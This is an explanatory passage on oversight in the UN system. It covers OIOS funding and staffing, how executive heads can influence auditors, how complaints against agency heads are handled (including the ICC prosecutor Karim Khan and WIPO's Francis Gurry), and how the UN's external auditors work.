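| OIOS funding (millions of dollars) | 2024 approved | 2025 approved | 2026 proposed |
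|---|---|---|---|
| Regular UN budget | 24.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Other assessed contributions, mainly for peacekeeping | 31.9 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Extrabudgetary money | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Total | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| Number of posts | 297 | 292 | 292 |

The proposed increase for 2026 comes entirely from the "other assessed" line. The regular budget, which pays for most oversight of the Secretariat outside peacekeeping, falls by $58,500. Extrabudgetary money pays for 19 of the 62 audits planned for that year.

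OIOS told the committee that all three of its divisions were short of staff. Internal audit was short five people, up from two a year earlier. The investigators expected 131 new cases under the regular budget in 2026 but could finish only 96, and they would need seven or eight more investigators to close the gap. The evaluators needed about seven more staff to keep to their eight-year cycle.

The evaluators' gap had been 15 a year earlier, although the division had 24 posts in both years. OIOS had previously planned around 162 subprogrammes, but for 2026 it grouped the work into 74 larger topics. The new method may well be more sensible, since some subprogrammes are tiny, but the smaller gap is not evidence of better coverage.

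OIOS nevertheless asked for no extra posts. It planned to fill vacancies, narrow some assignments and concentrate on higher risks. Its managers may have thought a request would be improper during a cash crisis, expected it to fail, or heard that it would be unwelcome. Nobody outside the UN can tell which, because each would have led to the same budget.

### Hiring

Even an approved budget does not guarantee staff. OIOS found critical gaps in its investigative capacity in 2023, so the 2025 budget proposal included another $1.5 million for investigations, a rise of 22%. It would fund temporary positions instead of permanent posts, so the number of investigative posts stayed at 33. The Assembly approved extra positions, but most stayed empty under the UN's general hiring restrictions.

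The restrictions applied across the Secretariat and were a response to a shortage of cash, so they are poor evidence of hostility to OIOS. Still, they let the administration undo a decision by the governing body. A department under investigation benefits when an investigator's post is vacant, whatever the reason. An exemption for oversight jobs would solve this, though other departments would ask for one too.

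Executive heads can also influence who works in the oversight office. In some organizations that Sukayri and Terzi reviewed, the executive head alone made the final choice of audit staff, generally from a shortlist. The inspectors thought this could keep the head of oversight from getting the best-qualified people. The Joint Inspection Unit had recommended in 2010 that organizations select audit staff independently of management, and 94% of those tracked said they had done so. The inspectors still found exceptions in 2016, which suggests that self-reports overstate compliance.

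Staff skills matter as well as loyalty. In 2016, only 56% of heads of oversight were satisfied that their staff had the skills the service needed. About three-quarters of audit staff were generalists, and about 7% were IT specialists. An office without IT auditors cannot examine computer systems closely, even if its charter gives it access to all of them.

The most public dispute over hiring at OIOS involved Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former head of Sweden's national audit office who ran OIOS from 2005. Devex's *Canadian Auditor is New Chief of UN Watchdog Office* reports that Ahlenius stepped down on 16 July 2010 and left a 50-page memo attacking the leadership of Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General. The Washington Post obtained the memo and reported its contents that month. Ahlenius accused Ban of undermining OIOS's independence. One of Ahlenius's main complaints was that Ban had blocked the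 choice of Robert Appleton, a former US prosecutor, as director of investigations. Ahlenius also alleged that Ban had tried to set up a separate investigative unit under his own control.

Ban's chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, called the memo unbalanced. He said that Ban fully accepted OIOS's operational independence, but that this independence did not excuse Ahlenius from following the UN's normal recruitment rules. Ban's advisers said that Ahlenius had not properly considered female candidates for the job.

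Both accounts could be largely accurate. The UN had good reasons to insist on considering women for senior jobs, and an oversight office that ignores staff rules is badly placed to enforce them. But applying the rule also gave Ban's office a veto over the appointment of the official who would investigate the Secretariat. Ahlenius was an interested party after five years of quarrels. Her memo was also franker than someone hoping for a second term would probably have been, but by the time it became public, she could no longer do anything for OIOS. The Assembly approved her successor, Carman Lapointe-Young of Canada, on 28 July, twelve days after Ahlenius left.

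### Access to records and choice of subjects

Managers can slow an audit without refusing a request, by sending an incomplete file, asking for the request in writing, or referring the auditor to a colleague on leave. OIOS's right to see all records and staff helps less against delay than against an outright refusal, because somebody still has to notice that a document is missing.

Open obstruction appears uncommon. Audit managers and staff told the inspectors Sukayri and Terzi that they had good access to people, documents and information, and felt no pressure to change their reports. The most reassuring views on independence came from heads of oversight and executive heads, who have reasons to present the relationship as healthy. The inspectors warned that the risk of interference would remain until organizations wrote the conditions of independence into their rules.

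Access also depends on travel money. Twelve of the 22 services had temporarily used remote auditing for part of their plans. UNRWA, for example, had audited its work in Syria remotely since the war began. Remote auditing suits low-risk offices with good computer records. In other places, auditors can see the records the local office has entered but cannot count the stock in its warehouse.

The power to choose what gets audited may matter more than access. In most organizations in 2016, the executive head approved the annual audit plan. Only the UN Secretariat, UNESCO and the International Civil Aviation Organization left the decision to the head of oversight, which Sukayri and Terzi considered the most independent arrangement. None of the 22 organizations gave the governing body a role in approving the plan. The inspectors defended this, partly because a public plan would give managers time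 to tidy up before the auditors came.

An executive head who approves the audit plan can influence it without removing anything, because auditors can learn which proposals are approved easily. In 2016, executive heads tended to want compliance audits, which test whether staff follow the rules, while governing bodies were more interested in whether programmes were worth the money. Many compliance audits concern country offices, far below the executive head. Audits of whether a major programme works are more likely to raise questions about decisions at headquarters.

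Judging by the surveys, internal auditors may have served executive heads best. Of the executive heads, 89% called internal audit's recommendations insightful and constructive, compared with 29% of the senior managers who had to carry them out. Governing bodies were also less satisfied with internal audit than executive heads were. Sukayri and Terzi suggested that auditors should reach out more to governing bodies and senior managers. That may be right, since managers are not neutral judges of recommendations addressed to them. But executive heads may also be pleased because auditors seldom criticize them.

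### Control over publication

An executive head who cannot stop a report may still be able to choose when it comes out and how many people read it. Managers normally comment on a draft, and a slow reply can delay the final version until after a board meeting. Passages that would interest the press can also be removed under confidentiality rules.

OIOS's 30-day rule for publishing audits, in force since June 2013, takes away most of the Secretary-General's discretion over when they are published. The rule matters because OIOS sent the Assembly only three of the 305 reports covered in its 2025 annual report, so member states have to look for the other audits on the website.

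Practice in 2016 varied much more in the rest of the system. At four of the 22 services, the head of audit did not report directly to the governing body. All 22 produced an annual or periodic report, which in some organizations was the only public account of what auditors had found. These reports normally have a word limit, because the UN must translate them into six languages, and many also have to cover investigations and evaluation. As a result, a serious finding about one office can get only one line in a table.

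Sukayri and Terzi insisted that governing bodies should be able to obtain any internal audit report on request, but left each organization to decide whether to publish. An auditor who expects journalists to read a report may word it more cautiously or leave some things for a private conversation. But readers can at least see when a published report is vague, and the inspectors heard that audit reports had generally improved in organizations that published them.

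Some organizations, including UNICEF and the World Bank, had replaced traditional recommendations with action plans that auditors and managers drew up together. Managers are more likely to act on a plan they helped write. But joint drafting also means that the two sides bargain before anything reaches the governing body, so nobody else knows what the auditors first wanted. People Sukayri and Terzi interviewed raised this risk themselves and wanted auditors to remain free to record a disagreement.

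### What audit committees can and cannot prevent

An oversight office can report pressure from the executive head to an audit committee. At the UN this is the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, whose five members report to the General Assembly. In February 2026 it asked OIOS how vacancies affected the office's work. It also met the Secretariat's finance and operations managers and representatives of the Board of Auditors, according to the United Nations' *Independent Audit Advisory Committee Holds Seventy-Third Session, 18-20 February*. Meeting both OIOS and management lets the committee compare their accounts.

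Committees are most useful against sudden, visible moves. If an executive head proposed to halve the audit budget or dismiss the head of oversight during a sensitive case, a committee could object before the governing body met. The executive head would then have to explain the decision in front of people who understand audit. Many would prefer to avoid that, so a committee can deter such moves without ever objecting.

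A committee can also ask whether the audit plan covers the main risks. In 2025 the UN's committee asked OIOS about a "disconnect" between the risks in the Secretariat's register and the auditors' priorities. OIOS replied that risks related to information technology and data took up a large share of its plan because most of its audits would examine those areas to some extent. The committee encouraged OIOS to show the connection more clearly. Such questions would make it harder for an oversight office to avoid an awkward subject year after year.

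Slow pressure is much harder for committees to stop. The UN's committee knew about the staff shortages in all three OIOS divisions when it reviewed the 2026 budget, and it still endorsed the proposal as submitted. For investigations, it cited the financial situation and doubted that more staff alone would solve the problem while complaints kept rising. It wanted OIOS to put the most serious cases first. This is reasonable advice for an office unlikely to get more money, but the endorsement gave member states little reason to offer more. If the committee had called the budget inadequate, any delegation that wanted stronger oversight could have quoted it.

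The committee also cannot hire an investigator, lift a hiring restriction or move money between departments. It leaves the grades of individual posts to a separate budget committee. Much of its information comes from OIOS and the Secretariat, so if OIOS has already decided not to ask for something, the committee sees a modest request with a plausible explanation.

Some audit committees elsewhere in the UN system were in a weak position. In 2016 large organizations and most medium-sized ones had an audit committee, but some smaller ones did not. Sukayri and Terzi wanted governing bodies to approve the committees' charters, hear how their members were chosen and comment on their performance. They also wanted each committee's chair to attend the governing body's meetings and answer questions. A committee is a weaker check on the executive head when that person picks its members and receives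 its advice first.

The clearest sign that audit committee members could do little about money is that only about a quarter of those in the 2015 surveys thought their organization's auditors had enough money and staff. Governing bodies were about as dissatisfied, although they had far more power to change the situation.

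## Who investigates the head of an organization?

If a purchasing officer at a UN agency reports that the director-general steered a contract to a friend, the complaint goes to the internal oversight office. The investigators there work for the director-general, and the head of the office may be waiting for the director-general to renew an employment contract or approve next year's audit plan. If the investigators substantiate the complaint, they hand the file to managers who also work for the director-general and normally decide on discipline in the director-general's name.

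When a subordinate investigates the executive head, even an innocent head suffers, since few people will believe an employee who clears the boss. The organization therefore needs an outside investigator and somebody senior enough to act on the findings. Only the governing body ranks above the executive head, but its members are diplomats and it has no investigators of its own. In many specialized agencies, the members' governments elected the executive head, so a finding of misconduct also reflects on their choice.

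### What UN inspectors found in 2006 and 2020

The Joint Inspection Unit's *Oversight Lacunae in the United Nations System* (2006) followed several heavily publicized cases of alleged wrongdoing by very senior officials. The inspectors concluded that most organizations were ill equipped to handle such cases. Many organizations told the inspectors they had no policy or procedure for them.

The inspectors asked each organization who would investigate its head, and 18 answered. Four specialized agencies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), had no rules for such an investigation. WHO's head of oversight would have asked the chair of the Executive Board how to proceed, and "maybe somebody external to WHO would do the investigation". The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) thought its external auditor could investigate. That might work for a false expense claim, but auditors have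 little practice in interviewing witnesses about harassment. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the director of administration, who worked for the head, would have led the investigation.

The inspectors wanted an independent external body to oversee these investigations, and they proposed their own unit, the JIU. It was the only external oversight body in the UN system with a mandate to investigate, and it reported to no executive head. The inspectors did not include the idea among their numbered recommendations.

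Fourteen years later, the JIU's *Review of the state of the investigation function* (Roscher, 2020) found that the position was better but still patchy. The rules were clearest for the UN's funds and programmes. The Secretary-General appoints their heads as UN staff members, so the ordinary staff rules apply to them. OIOS or a panel chosen by the Secretary-General can investigate them, and the Secretary-General decides whether to start disciplinary proceedings.

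Some organizations had written rules that were poorly suited to complaints against their own heads. At UNDP, the director of the audit and investigations office would assess such a complaint and decide whether to open a case. Another organization's investigators would then investigate it. Roscher thought the first step created a conflict of interest, because the director would be judging a complaint against a superior. The World Food Programme sent complaints about its head to the Secretary-General and the head of FAO, but its charter did not cover what they should do next.

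The Secretary-General does not appoint the heads of most specialized agencies, and only a few of these agencies had any provisions. Roscher described six.

| Agency | First assessment | Decision to investigate | Investigation | Decision on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO (shipping) | Internal oversight office | Council | JIU or another UN organization's investigators | Council |
| WIPO (intellectual property) | Head of internal oversight or an outside service | Head of internal oversight or an outside service | Outside investigators | Not specified |
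| ITU (telecommunications) | Chair of the audit committee or the Council | Chair of the Council | Not specified | Not specified |
| UNIDO (industrial development) | Internal oversight office | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| UPU (post) | Chair of the Council | Chair of the Council, after consulting members | Council | Council |
| WMO (weather) | President of the Congress | President of the Congress | Executive Council | Executive Council |

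IMO had gone from one of the worst arrangements in 2006 to the most complete of the six. UPU and WMO had provisions for every column of the table, but both relied on a council of member states to investigate, weigh the evidence and decide what to do. These provisions came from their elected heads' terms of employment, not from a formal procedure.

Roscher recommended that governing bodies adopt formal procedures by the end of 2021. Drawing on a draft by the UN system's investigators, Roscher called for an external investigative body, clear rules on who receives a complaint and decides whether to refer it, and a defined process for the governing body to follow once it has the findings. An audit committee should have a role only if the executive head neither appoints it nor receives its reports. The draft also extended existing protection against bad-faith allegations to executive heads. Roscher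 suggested that elected heads' contracts make them subject to the staff rules, which would establish what counts as misconduct but not who decides cases.

### The Secretary-General

No rule clearly covers an allegation against the UN Secretary-General from beginning to end. In 2006 the UN told the inspectors that OIOS handled cases involving executive heads "in the normal course of its work". That could include the Secretary-General or only the heads of funds and programmes. The legal framework that Roscher described in 2020 covers those heads in detail and has the Secretary-General decide their cases.

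OIOS could probably investigate the Secretary-General and report to the General Assembly, but the official who decides on discipline in the Secretariat acts on the Secretary-General's behalf. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, but the Charter contains no procedure for removal. Under the 1946 convention on immunity, the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's immunity, which would let a national court proceed, though a permanent member could presumably veto the waiver.

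The main precedent is an ad hoc inquiry. Kofi Annan, as UN Secretary-General, appointed the outside committee that investigated the Oil-for-Food programme, and the committee also examined his conduct.

Roscher also found no formal procedure for handling accusations against the head of OIOS. The Secretary-General decides whether to investigate, appoints the investigators and receives their report. Each of the two officials is therefore the person most likely to handle a complaint against the other, and each has a reason to avoid starting a conflict.

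### The complaint against the ICC prosecutor

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. It is not part of the UN. Its 125 member states meet as the Assembly of States Parties, and a 21-member Bureau acts for the Assembly between sessions. The prosecutor runs an independent office within the court and answers to the Assembly, which elects the prosecutor and can remove them. Karim Khan, a British barrister, took office in 2021 for a nine-year term.

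On paper, the International Criminal Court (ICC) had already solved the problem of investigators being subordinate to the person they investigate. Its treaty, the Rome Statute, provides for an Independent Oversight Mechanism, which the Assembly of States Parties set up. The mechanism does not work for the prosecutor and can investigate elected officials, including the prosecutor.

The mechanism received the first report on 3 May 2024. Two of Khan's co-workers alleged that he had committed sexual misconduct against a woman who worked for him, according to the Associated Press' *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work* (2026). The mechanism closed the matter after five days because the woman, who said she feared retaliation, did not want to file a formal complaint. Later that month, Khan applied for arrest warrants against the Israeli prime minister,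 Benjamin Netanyahu, and leaders of Hamas.

Closing the file respected the woman's wishes, and investigators have good reasons not to force an inquiry on an alleged victim. But fear of retaliation is strongest when the accused heads the office. The woman later told CNN that Khan "was not just my boss, he was everyone's boss", as quoted in AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over allegations of sexual misconduct* (2026). A rule that depends on a formal complaint from a junior employee will therefore fail most often where it is most needed.

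The allegations became public in October 2024. *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings Involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), which the human rights federation FIDH wrote with five other organizations, several of which work on gender justice and victims' rights, describes what followed. Khan denied the allegations and asked the mechanism to open an investigation immediately. In November, the mechanism told the Bureau that it would not object to an outside investigation if the woman wanted one, and mentioned the risk of a perceived conflict of interest. By then, any new inquiry would also have had to examine the mechanism's own decision to close the case.

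The Assembly's presidency gave the investigation to OIOS. OIOS had experienced investigators with no ties to the court but, as Journalists for Justice pointed out, no formal mandate under the Rome Statute. Its terms of reference are still secret. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, considers it indisputable that the ordinary procedure did not work.

Khan stayed in charge for the first months of the inquiry, so potential witnesses were working for the man they might have to give evidence about. He went on leave on 16 May 2025, a little over a year after the first report, and the deputy prosecutors took over.

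OIOS interviewed Khan, the woman and other witnesses, collected more than 5,000 pages of material and delivered a report of about 150 pages in December 2025. The Associated Press, which obtained a copy, reported that investigators had found evidence of non-consensual sexual contact in Khan's office, at his home and on work trips. Press reports collected by FIDH also mention evidence of retaliation against two employees who had passed on the allegations. Khan denies any inappropriate conduct towards the woman, including non-consensual contact or a consensual relationship.

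Because the report is confidential, people have described it in very different ways. Khan's lawyers counted 137 findings and said that none was a finding of misconduct. A committee of American international lawyers wrote in a statement by ABILA (2026) that OIOS had concluded that non-consensual contact took place. These descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because the Assembly had asked OIOS to establish facts and left others to decide whether those facts were misconduct. The absence of a misconduct finding is therefore weak evidence of Khan's guilt or innocence.

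### The judges and the diplomats disagree

In June 2025 the Bureau created a panel of three outside judges to advise on the OIOS report. It told them to assess the report's facts under the court's rules and not to do their own fact-finding. The panel delivered 85 pages of advice on 9 March 2026. The judges unanimously advised that the findings did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty, according to the Associated Press, which saw their conclusions.

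The judges' reasons were mostly about the investigation. They wrote that OIOS had not said which witnesses it believed and had left inconsistencies between their accounts unresolved. Several disputes would need settling before anyone could properly classify the facts, but the judges felt compelled to give an answer anyway. They also applied the criminal standard of proof, beyond a reasonable doubt, and so concluded that the file did not prove the case to that standard, which falls well short of finding that the events did not happen.

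The Bureau disagreed. On 8 June 2026 it referred the case to the full Assembly and suspended Khan with immediate effect. It did not publish its reasoning, and accounts of its conclusion differ. The Straits Times' *ICC members dismiss prosecutor Karim Khan* reports that the Bureau decided Khan had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer. The Jerusalem Post's headline was *ICC prosecutor Khan should be fired over sexual abuse, says oversight panel*. A consensual relationship with a direct subordinate can break workplace rules but is a much less serious charge than abuse. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two the Bureau thought the evidence supported.

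The Assembly met in New York on 24 July 2026 and voted by secret ballot to remove Khan. Of the 125 members, 82 voted for removal, 13 voted against and 15 abstained, according to AFP. The Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta, announced that Khan had committed serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty. Khan was the first ICC prosecutor to be removed this way. In September Khan's team was still discussing a legal challenge, which Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* (2026) described as unlikely to succeed.

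### Objections to the process, and the replies

Critics objected most strongly to the Bureau's decision to override the judges. Opinio Juris' *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (2026) argued that member states were entitled to know, before they voted, why the Bureau had rejected the advice of experts it had chosen. Sergey Vasiliev, a specialist on the court, warned in Middle East Eye that officials would appear to be discounting the panel's report because of its conclusions.

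FIDH and its co-authors replied that the panel's role was advisory from the start and that the rules expressly allow the Bureau to disagree. Ordinary staff cases at the ICC work similarly. An advisory board makes recommendations, and the prosecutor, who decides cases in that office, is free to depart from them. This answers the legal point, but a body that overrules three judges on a question of evidence should explain why. The Bureau could have published a short statement about the standard of proof and the charge without breaching confidentiality.

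The standard of proof may account for much of the disagreement. The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from the ICC, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt before an organization punishes staff for misconduct, so the judges had a basis for using that standard. FIDH stresses that removing an official is an administrative matter, not a criminal trial. The UN needs only clear and convincing evidence to dismiss its own staff, and OIOS usually writes its reports for that system, so evidence that would be enough for the UN's managers could be insufficient for the ICC's judges.

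Khan's lawyers also said that he never had a fair hearing. *War crimes court votes to remove prosecutor Karim Khan* (Alacaci, 2026) reports their complaint that the Assembly did not let Khan or his representatives speak before the vote. Article 46 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* gives an accused official "full opportunity" to present evidence and make submissions, and then excludes that person from the rest of the deliberations. Khan made written submissions to the panel and the Bureau, and the Assembly had both, according to Kaukoranta's closing remarks in the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*. Whether written submissions are enough depends on how one reads "full", but they are a weak substitute for speaking in person when the outcome depends on whom to believe.

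The lawyers also objected that the voting procedure had changed during the case, from a separate two-thirds vote on whether serious misconduct had occurred to a single motion that needed an absolute majority, or 63 states. Opinio Juris' *The Bureau Cannot Bind the ASP to a Finding of Serious Misconduct* (2026) had argued that the whole Assembly must find serious misconduct before it votes on removal. FIDH believed the Bureau had already settled whether serious misconduct had occurred, so a vote against removal would only have sent the case back for a lighter penalty. The Assembly announced the finding and the removal as one decision.

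The change probably made no difference to the result. The 82 votes were two short of two-thirds of all 125 members, but they were about 86% of the votes cast for or against, and about 75% if abstentions count. On matters of substance, the Rome Statute normally requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, so 82 votes would have been enough to remove Khan if states had voted the same way on both questions.

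The Assembly also rewrote its rules on disciplining elected officials on 5 December 2025, six days before the OIOS report arrived. Changing the rules in the middle of a case looks bad even if the new ones are fair. The court had time to do it earlier, since an expert review made recommendations on complaints against elected officials, including the use of panels, in 2020.

Some of the objections were political. Khan's lawyers said he was the target of an orchestrated campaign over the Israeli warrants. The United States had imposed sanctions on him because of those warrants, and Opinio Juris' *The Institutional Process against the Prosecutor* (2026) objected to holding the vote in New York for that reason. The reported reason for choosing New York was that all 125 members have diplomats at the UN. Opinio Juris' *Failing the Institution?* (2025) alleged that at least two Bureau members had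 compromised the inquiry by dealing directly with people involved in it, but relied partly on private correspondence.

According to FIDH, no public evidence shows that the staff who reported Khan were part of a plot. It cites press reports that private intelligence firms in London spent months looking for links between the woman and Israel and found none. The firms reportedly also collected information on the Assembly's president, and Dutch police were investigating. The woman told CNN that she hesitated to come forward partly because she feared harming the court's work. The court did face pressure from Washington and elsewhere, but that doesn't show whether the allegations were true.

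### The Gurry case at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, faced a similar problem a decade earlier. In April 2014 James Pooley, one of its deputy directors-general, accused the director-general, Francis Gurry, of involvement in secretly collecting DNA from staff members' belongings in 2008, during a search for the author of anonymous letters. Pooley also alleged that Gurry had steered a computer services contract to a company run by an acquaintance. Gurry denied wrongdoing. The member states confirmed him for a second six-year term the following month, before anyone had investigated the allegations.

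OIOS took on the investigation in 2015 and reported in February 2016. It found no evidence that Gurry had taken part in collecting the DNA samples. But it found that Gurry had influenced the award of the contract, and it recommended that the chair of WIPO's General Assembly consider action. Several member states complained that they could not see the confidential report. Later that year the member states closed the matter without a penalty, and Gurry served out the term.

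WIPO revised its oversight charter after the affair. In 2006 it had told the inspectors only that member states would examine a complaint against the director-general, but by 2020 it had the procedure shown in the table above. Roscher adds that WIPO's independent audit committee advises on the first assessment and on whether to open a case. The outside investigators' report goes to the chairs of two bodies of member states, with copies to the audit committee, the external auditor and the head of internal oversight.

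Having more than one recipient is useful because a single chair cannot quietly shelve the report. But the revised rules did not cover how member states should reach a conclusion on the report, the stage at which the Gurry case had ended without a clear explanation.

### Finding facts, judging them and deciding the penalty

The Khan and Gurry cases both went wrong partly because the organizations did not separate three jobs. An investigator has to establish what happened, including which witnesses are credible. Someone with legal training then has to judge whether those facts amount to a breach of the rules, and to what standard of proof. Finally, someone with authority over the official has to choose a penalty.

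In the Khan case, the judges said that OIOS had gathered the evidence without resolving its main contradictions. The judges could not resolve them either, because their mandate ruled out fact-finding. Working from documents, the Bureau then reached a conclusion that seems to have required believing one side. It may well have been right, since thousands of pages can make some accounts much more plausible than others. But government representatives decided whom to believe, rather than the people best placed to hear the witnesses.

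WIPO's member states had facts from OIOS and the power to impose a penalty, but they closed the case before any independent body had publicly judged whether influencing the contract was misconduct. Staff therefore could not tell whether the states thought that the conduct was acceptable, that OIOS had not proved it, or that punishing a newly re-elected director-general was too much trouble.

An organization could avoid most of this by setting out each role in its rules before a case arises. The outside investigators would have to state which accounts they believed and why. A standing panel of judges would assess the findings against a published standard, and could send the file back or question a few witnesses itself. The governing body would decide only the penalty, unless it published reasons for departing from the panel's conclusions. This takes time and money, and a complainant may have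 to tell the story again. The Khan case took more than two years without that extra step, so an early decision on leave or suspension also matters.

The executive head can also end a case by resigning, as the head of the UN's project-services agency, UNOPS, did in 2022. If the rules let an investigation continue after a resignation, the governing body would at least get an account of what happened.

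None of these steps determines what the organization owes the person who complained. The International Labour Organization's tribunal treats a harassment claim and a misconduct report as separate matters, and an organization that deals only with discipline makes a legal error. In June 2026 FIDH found no public sign that the ICC had assigned anyone to rule on the woman's harassment claim.

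## What do external auditors check, and who chooses them?

The external auditor is the only regular examiner whom an executive head can't hire or dismiss. Its job is narrower than that of an internal oversight office, since it doesn't take complaints from staff or build disciplinary cases. Its main task is to tell the governing body whether the organization's accounts are reliable. Most auditors also report on how well managers run the organization.

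### The opinion and the long report

Each year an organization's finance staff prepare statements of what it owns, owes, received and spent. The auditor tests these statements and signs an opinion on them. An unqualified, or "clean", opinion means that the auditor found the statements fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means that they are fair apart from a stated problem, such as warehouse stock that nobody could count. If errors are so large and widespread that the statements are misleading, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who could not get enough evidence to form an opinion issues a disclaimer instead.

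An error is material if, alone or together with others, it could change a decision that a reader bases on the accounts. Before they begin, auditors set a threshold, often between 0.5% and 2% of the organization's spending, and design their tests to catch errors above it. They can also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature, such as a failure to disclose a payment to the executive head.

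The long report covers management, including late deliveries, weak checks on partner organizations and purchases that broke the rules. At the UN, it includes performance audits, which assess whether an organization gets value for its money. Governments that read only the opinion miss most of what the auditors found. For example, the auditors gave UNOPS an unqualified opinion for 2023, but the agency was still working through their recommendations for that year when it wrote its *Report on the implementation of the recommendations of the United Nations Board* (2025).

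### A clean opinion despite a crooked purchasing manager

Suppose an agency spends $2 billion a year and its auditor sets materiality at 1%, or $20 million. That year, a purchasing manager awards 60 consultancy contracts, worth $50,000 each, to a friend's company that does almost no work. The agency loses $3 million, less than a sixth of the auditor's threshold.

The auditor may never see any of these contracts. If the agency makes 100,000 payments a year and the auditor tests 400 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 60 is about 21%. Auditors often weight their samples towards larger sums. If every dollar has the same chance of selection, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 45%. Even if the auditor does pick one, they will probably find a signed contract, an invoice and a note confirming the work, because the manager has arranged all three.

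The accounts are also close to correct, since they show $3 million paid to consultants and the agency did pay it. An unqualified opinion would therefore be right by the profession's standards, even though a manager had stolen from the agency all year. Harassment and retaliation may not affect the accounts at all.

Auditing standards require auditors to consider the risk of fraud and to report suspicions to the people in charge. The UN's auditors also state whether the transactions they tested complied with its financial rules in all significant respects, so the audit covers some misconduct, but only in those transactions.

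### The UN Board of Auditors

When one of the Board's three seats becomes vacant, the General Assembly's budget committee (the Fifth Committee) recommends a country, and the Assembly appoints that country's auditor-general.

Members of the UN Board of Auditors serve six years and, under a rule that took effect in July 2002, cannot serve two terms in a row, according to the United Nations' *Appointment of a member of the Board of Auditors* (2021). Before that, Colombia held a seat from 1948 to 1978 and Ghana from 1976 to 2000, according to the Board's *General Matters*. Even after the rule took effect, South Africa, which had joined in 2000, stayed until 2012 because the Fifth Committee recommended it by acclamation in 2005 for another six years. That may have been part of the changeover to the new terms.

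One country's term now ends every two years. Indonesia replaced China on 1 July 2026 and will serve until 2032. France's term ends in June 2028 and Brazil's in June 2030.

The auditors-general have other jobs, and the Board expects them for only about two weeks of meetings a year. Each posts a full-time director to New York, and the three directors form the Audit Operations Committee, which runs the work. In 2021 the three national offices were supplying about 3,800 auditor-weeks a year, equivalent to roughly 80 people working full time, or a little over a quarter of the number of posts at OIOS. The Board approves 27 to 30 reports a year, so an average report takes roughly 130 auditor-weeks. A large peacekeeping audit presumably takes far more, and an audit of a small training institute far less.

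One member of the UN Board of Auditors leads each audit. The table, based on the Board's *United Nations Organizations Audited*, shows how the Board divided the work before Indonesia joined.

| Lead auditor | Bodies audited, before July 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | UN headquarters, UNRWA, UNOPS, the environment programme (UNEP), UN-Habitat, the International Trade Centre |
| France | Peacekeeping operations, UNHCR, UNDP, the UN Capital Development Fund, the secretariats of the climate and desertification conventions, the renovation of the UN's Geneva headquarters |
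| Brazil | UNICEF, UNFPA, UN-Women, the staff pension fund, the drugs and crime office, the UN University, the training institute UNITAR, the successor body to the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals |

The lead office does the fieldwork, but all three members share responsibility for the result. Under the UN Board of Auditors' *Rules of Procedure* (2005, last amended in 2013), the lead director drafts a management letter to the executive head. The other two directors have five working days to comment, and the Board counts no comment as approval. The directors' committee holds at least one formal session on each draft report to the Assembly, where two of the three can decide if they cannot all agree. The Board's members then approve and sign the report, after which nobody may alter the text without the Board's consent, except to correct obvious errors.

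This protects reports from careless or slanted wording but is less effective at catching omissions, because the other two directors read what the lead auditor has written and did not visit the offices themselves.

A member who disagrees with the other two can say so in the published report or have the dissent noted in the Board's records. The records are confidential, so member states might never learn of a dissent recorded only there.

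### Rotation and handover

The Board allocates its audits each year. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, an expert group that examines UN budgets for the Assembly, must agree to the allocation.

When the Assembly elects a new member, the three sitting members decide whether to change the audit assignments, so the new member does not automatically take over those of the country it replaces. The incoming member attends that meeting as an observer. The following year, according to the UN Board of Auditors' *Handover Guidelines for Changes in the Member of the United Nations Board*, the outgoing and incoming offices sign a handover statement and transfer working documents. The outgoing office also explains its methods, main findings and unresolved issues, and stays available for questions for a reasonable period.

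When auditors rotate, a new team may need most of its first year to understand unusual arrangements, such as peacekeeping contracts and payments to governments that supply troops. But rotation gives each office a reason to be careful, because a successor from another country will soon read its files and may notice what it missed.

### One national office for each agency

Specialized agencies usually appoint a single national audit office as their external auditor. At the World Health Organization, for instance, the assembly of member states appoints one member's auditor-general and receives the audit reports, according to WHO's *External audit*. Under the single audit principle, donor governments rely on this auditor instead of sending their own.

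A dozen national offices audit most of the UN system. The UN Panel of External Auditors' *Panel Members and Organizations Audited* lists India as auditor of the WHO, the International Labour Organization and the nuclear agency, the IAEA. Indonesia audits the shipping agency, IMO, and the intellectual property agency, WIPO, and also has a new seat on the Board. Egypt audits the Food and Agriculture Organization, Germany the World Food Programme, Italy the weather agency and the United Kingdom the telecommunications agency, ITU.

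Not all of these offices face the Board's ban on consecutive terms. An earlier version of the Panel's list had the British term at ITU ending in December 2025, and the current one has it ending two years later. An auditor who hopes for an extension has some reason not to annoy whoever decides on it. Formally that is the governing body, which is better than the executive head, but its members often ask the organization's finance staff whether the auditor has been easy to work with.

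A single office also lacks the check that the UN Board gets from having two other countries review its drafts. The Panel of External Auditors, which the General Assembly created in 1959, provides a little of this. It consists of the Board's members and the auditors of the specialized agencies and the IAEA. They coordinate their audits and exchange information on methods and findings, according to the Panel's *Mandate, Panel Members and Organizations Audited*. The Panel can send comments on an organization's accounts and financial procedures to its executive head, who can ask for the Panel's opinion through the organization's auditor. The Panel has no stated power to correct a member's audit. Its sixty-fifth session, chaired by the British auditor-general, Gareth Davies, lasted two days in November 2025.

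### What the profession's guidance asks for

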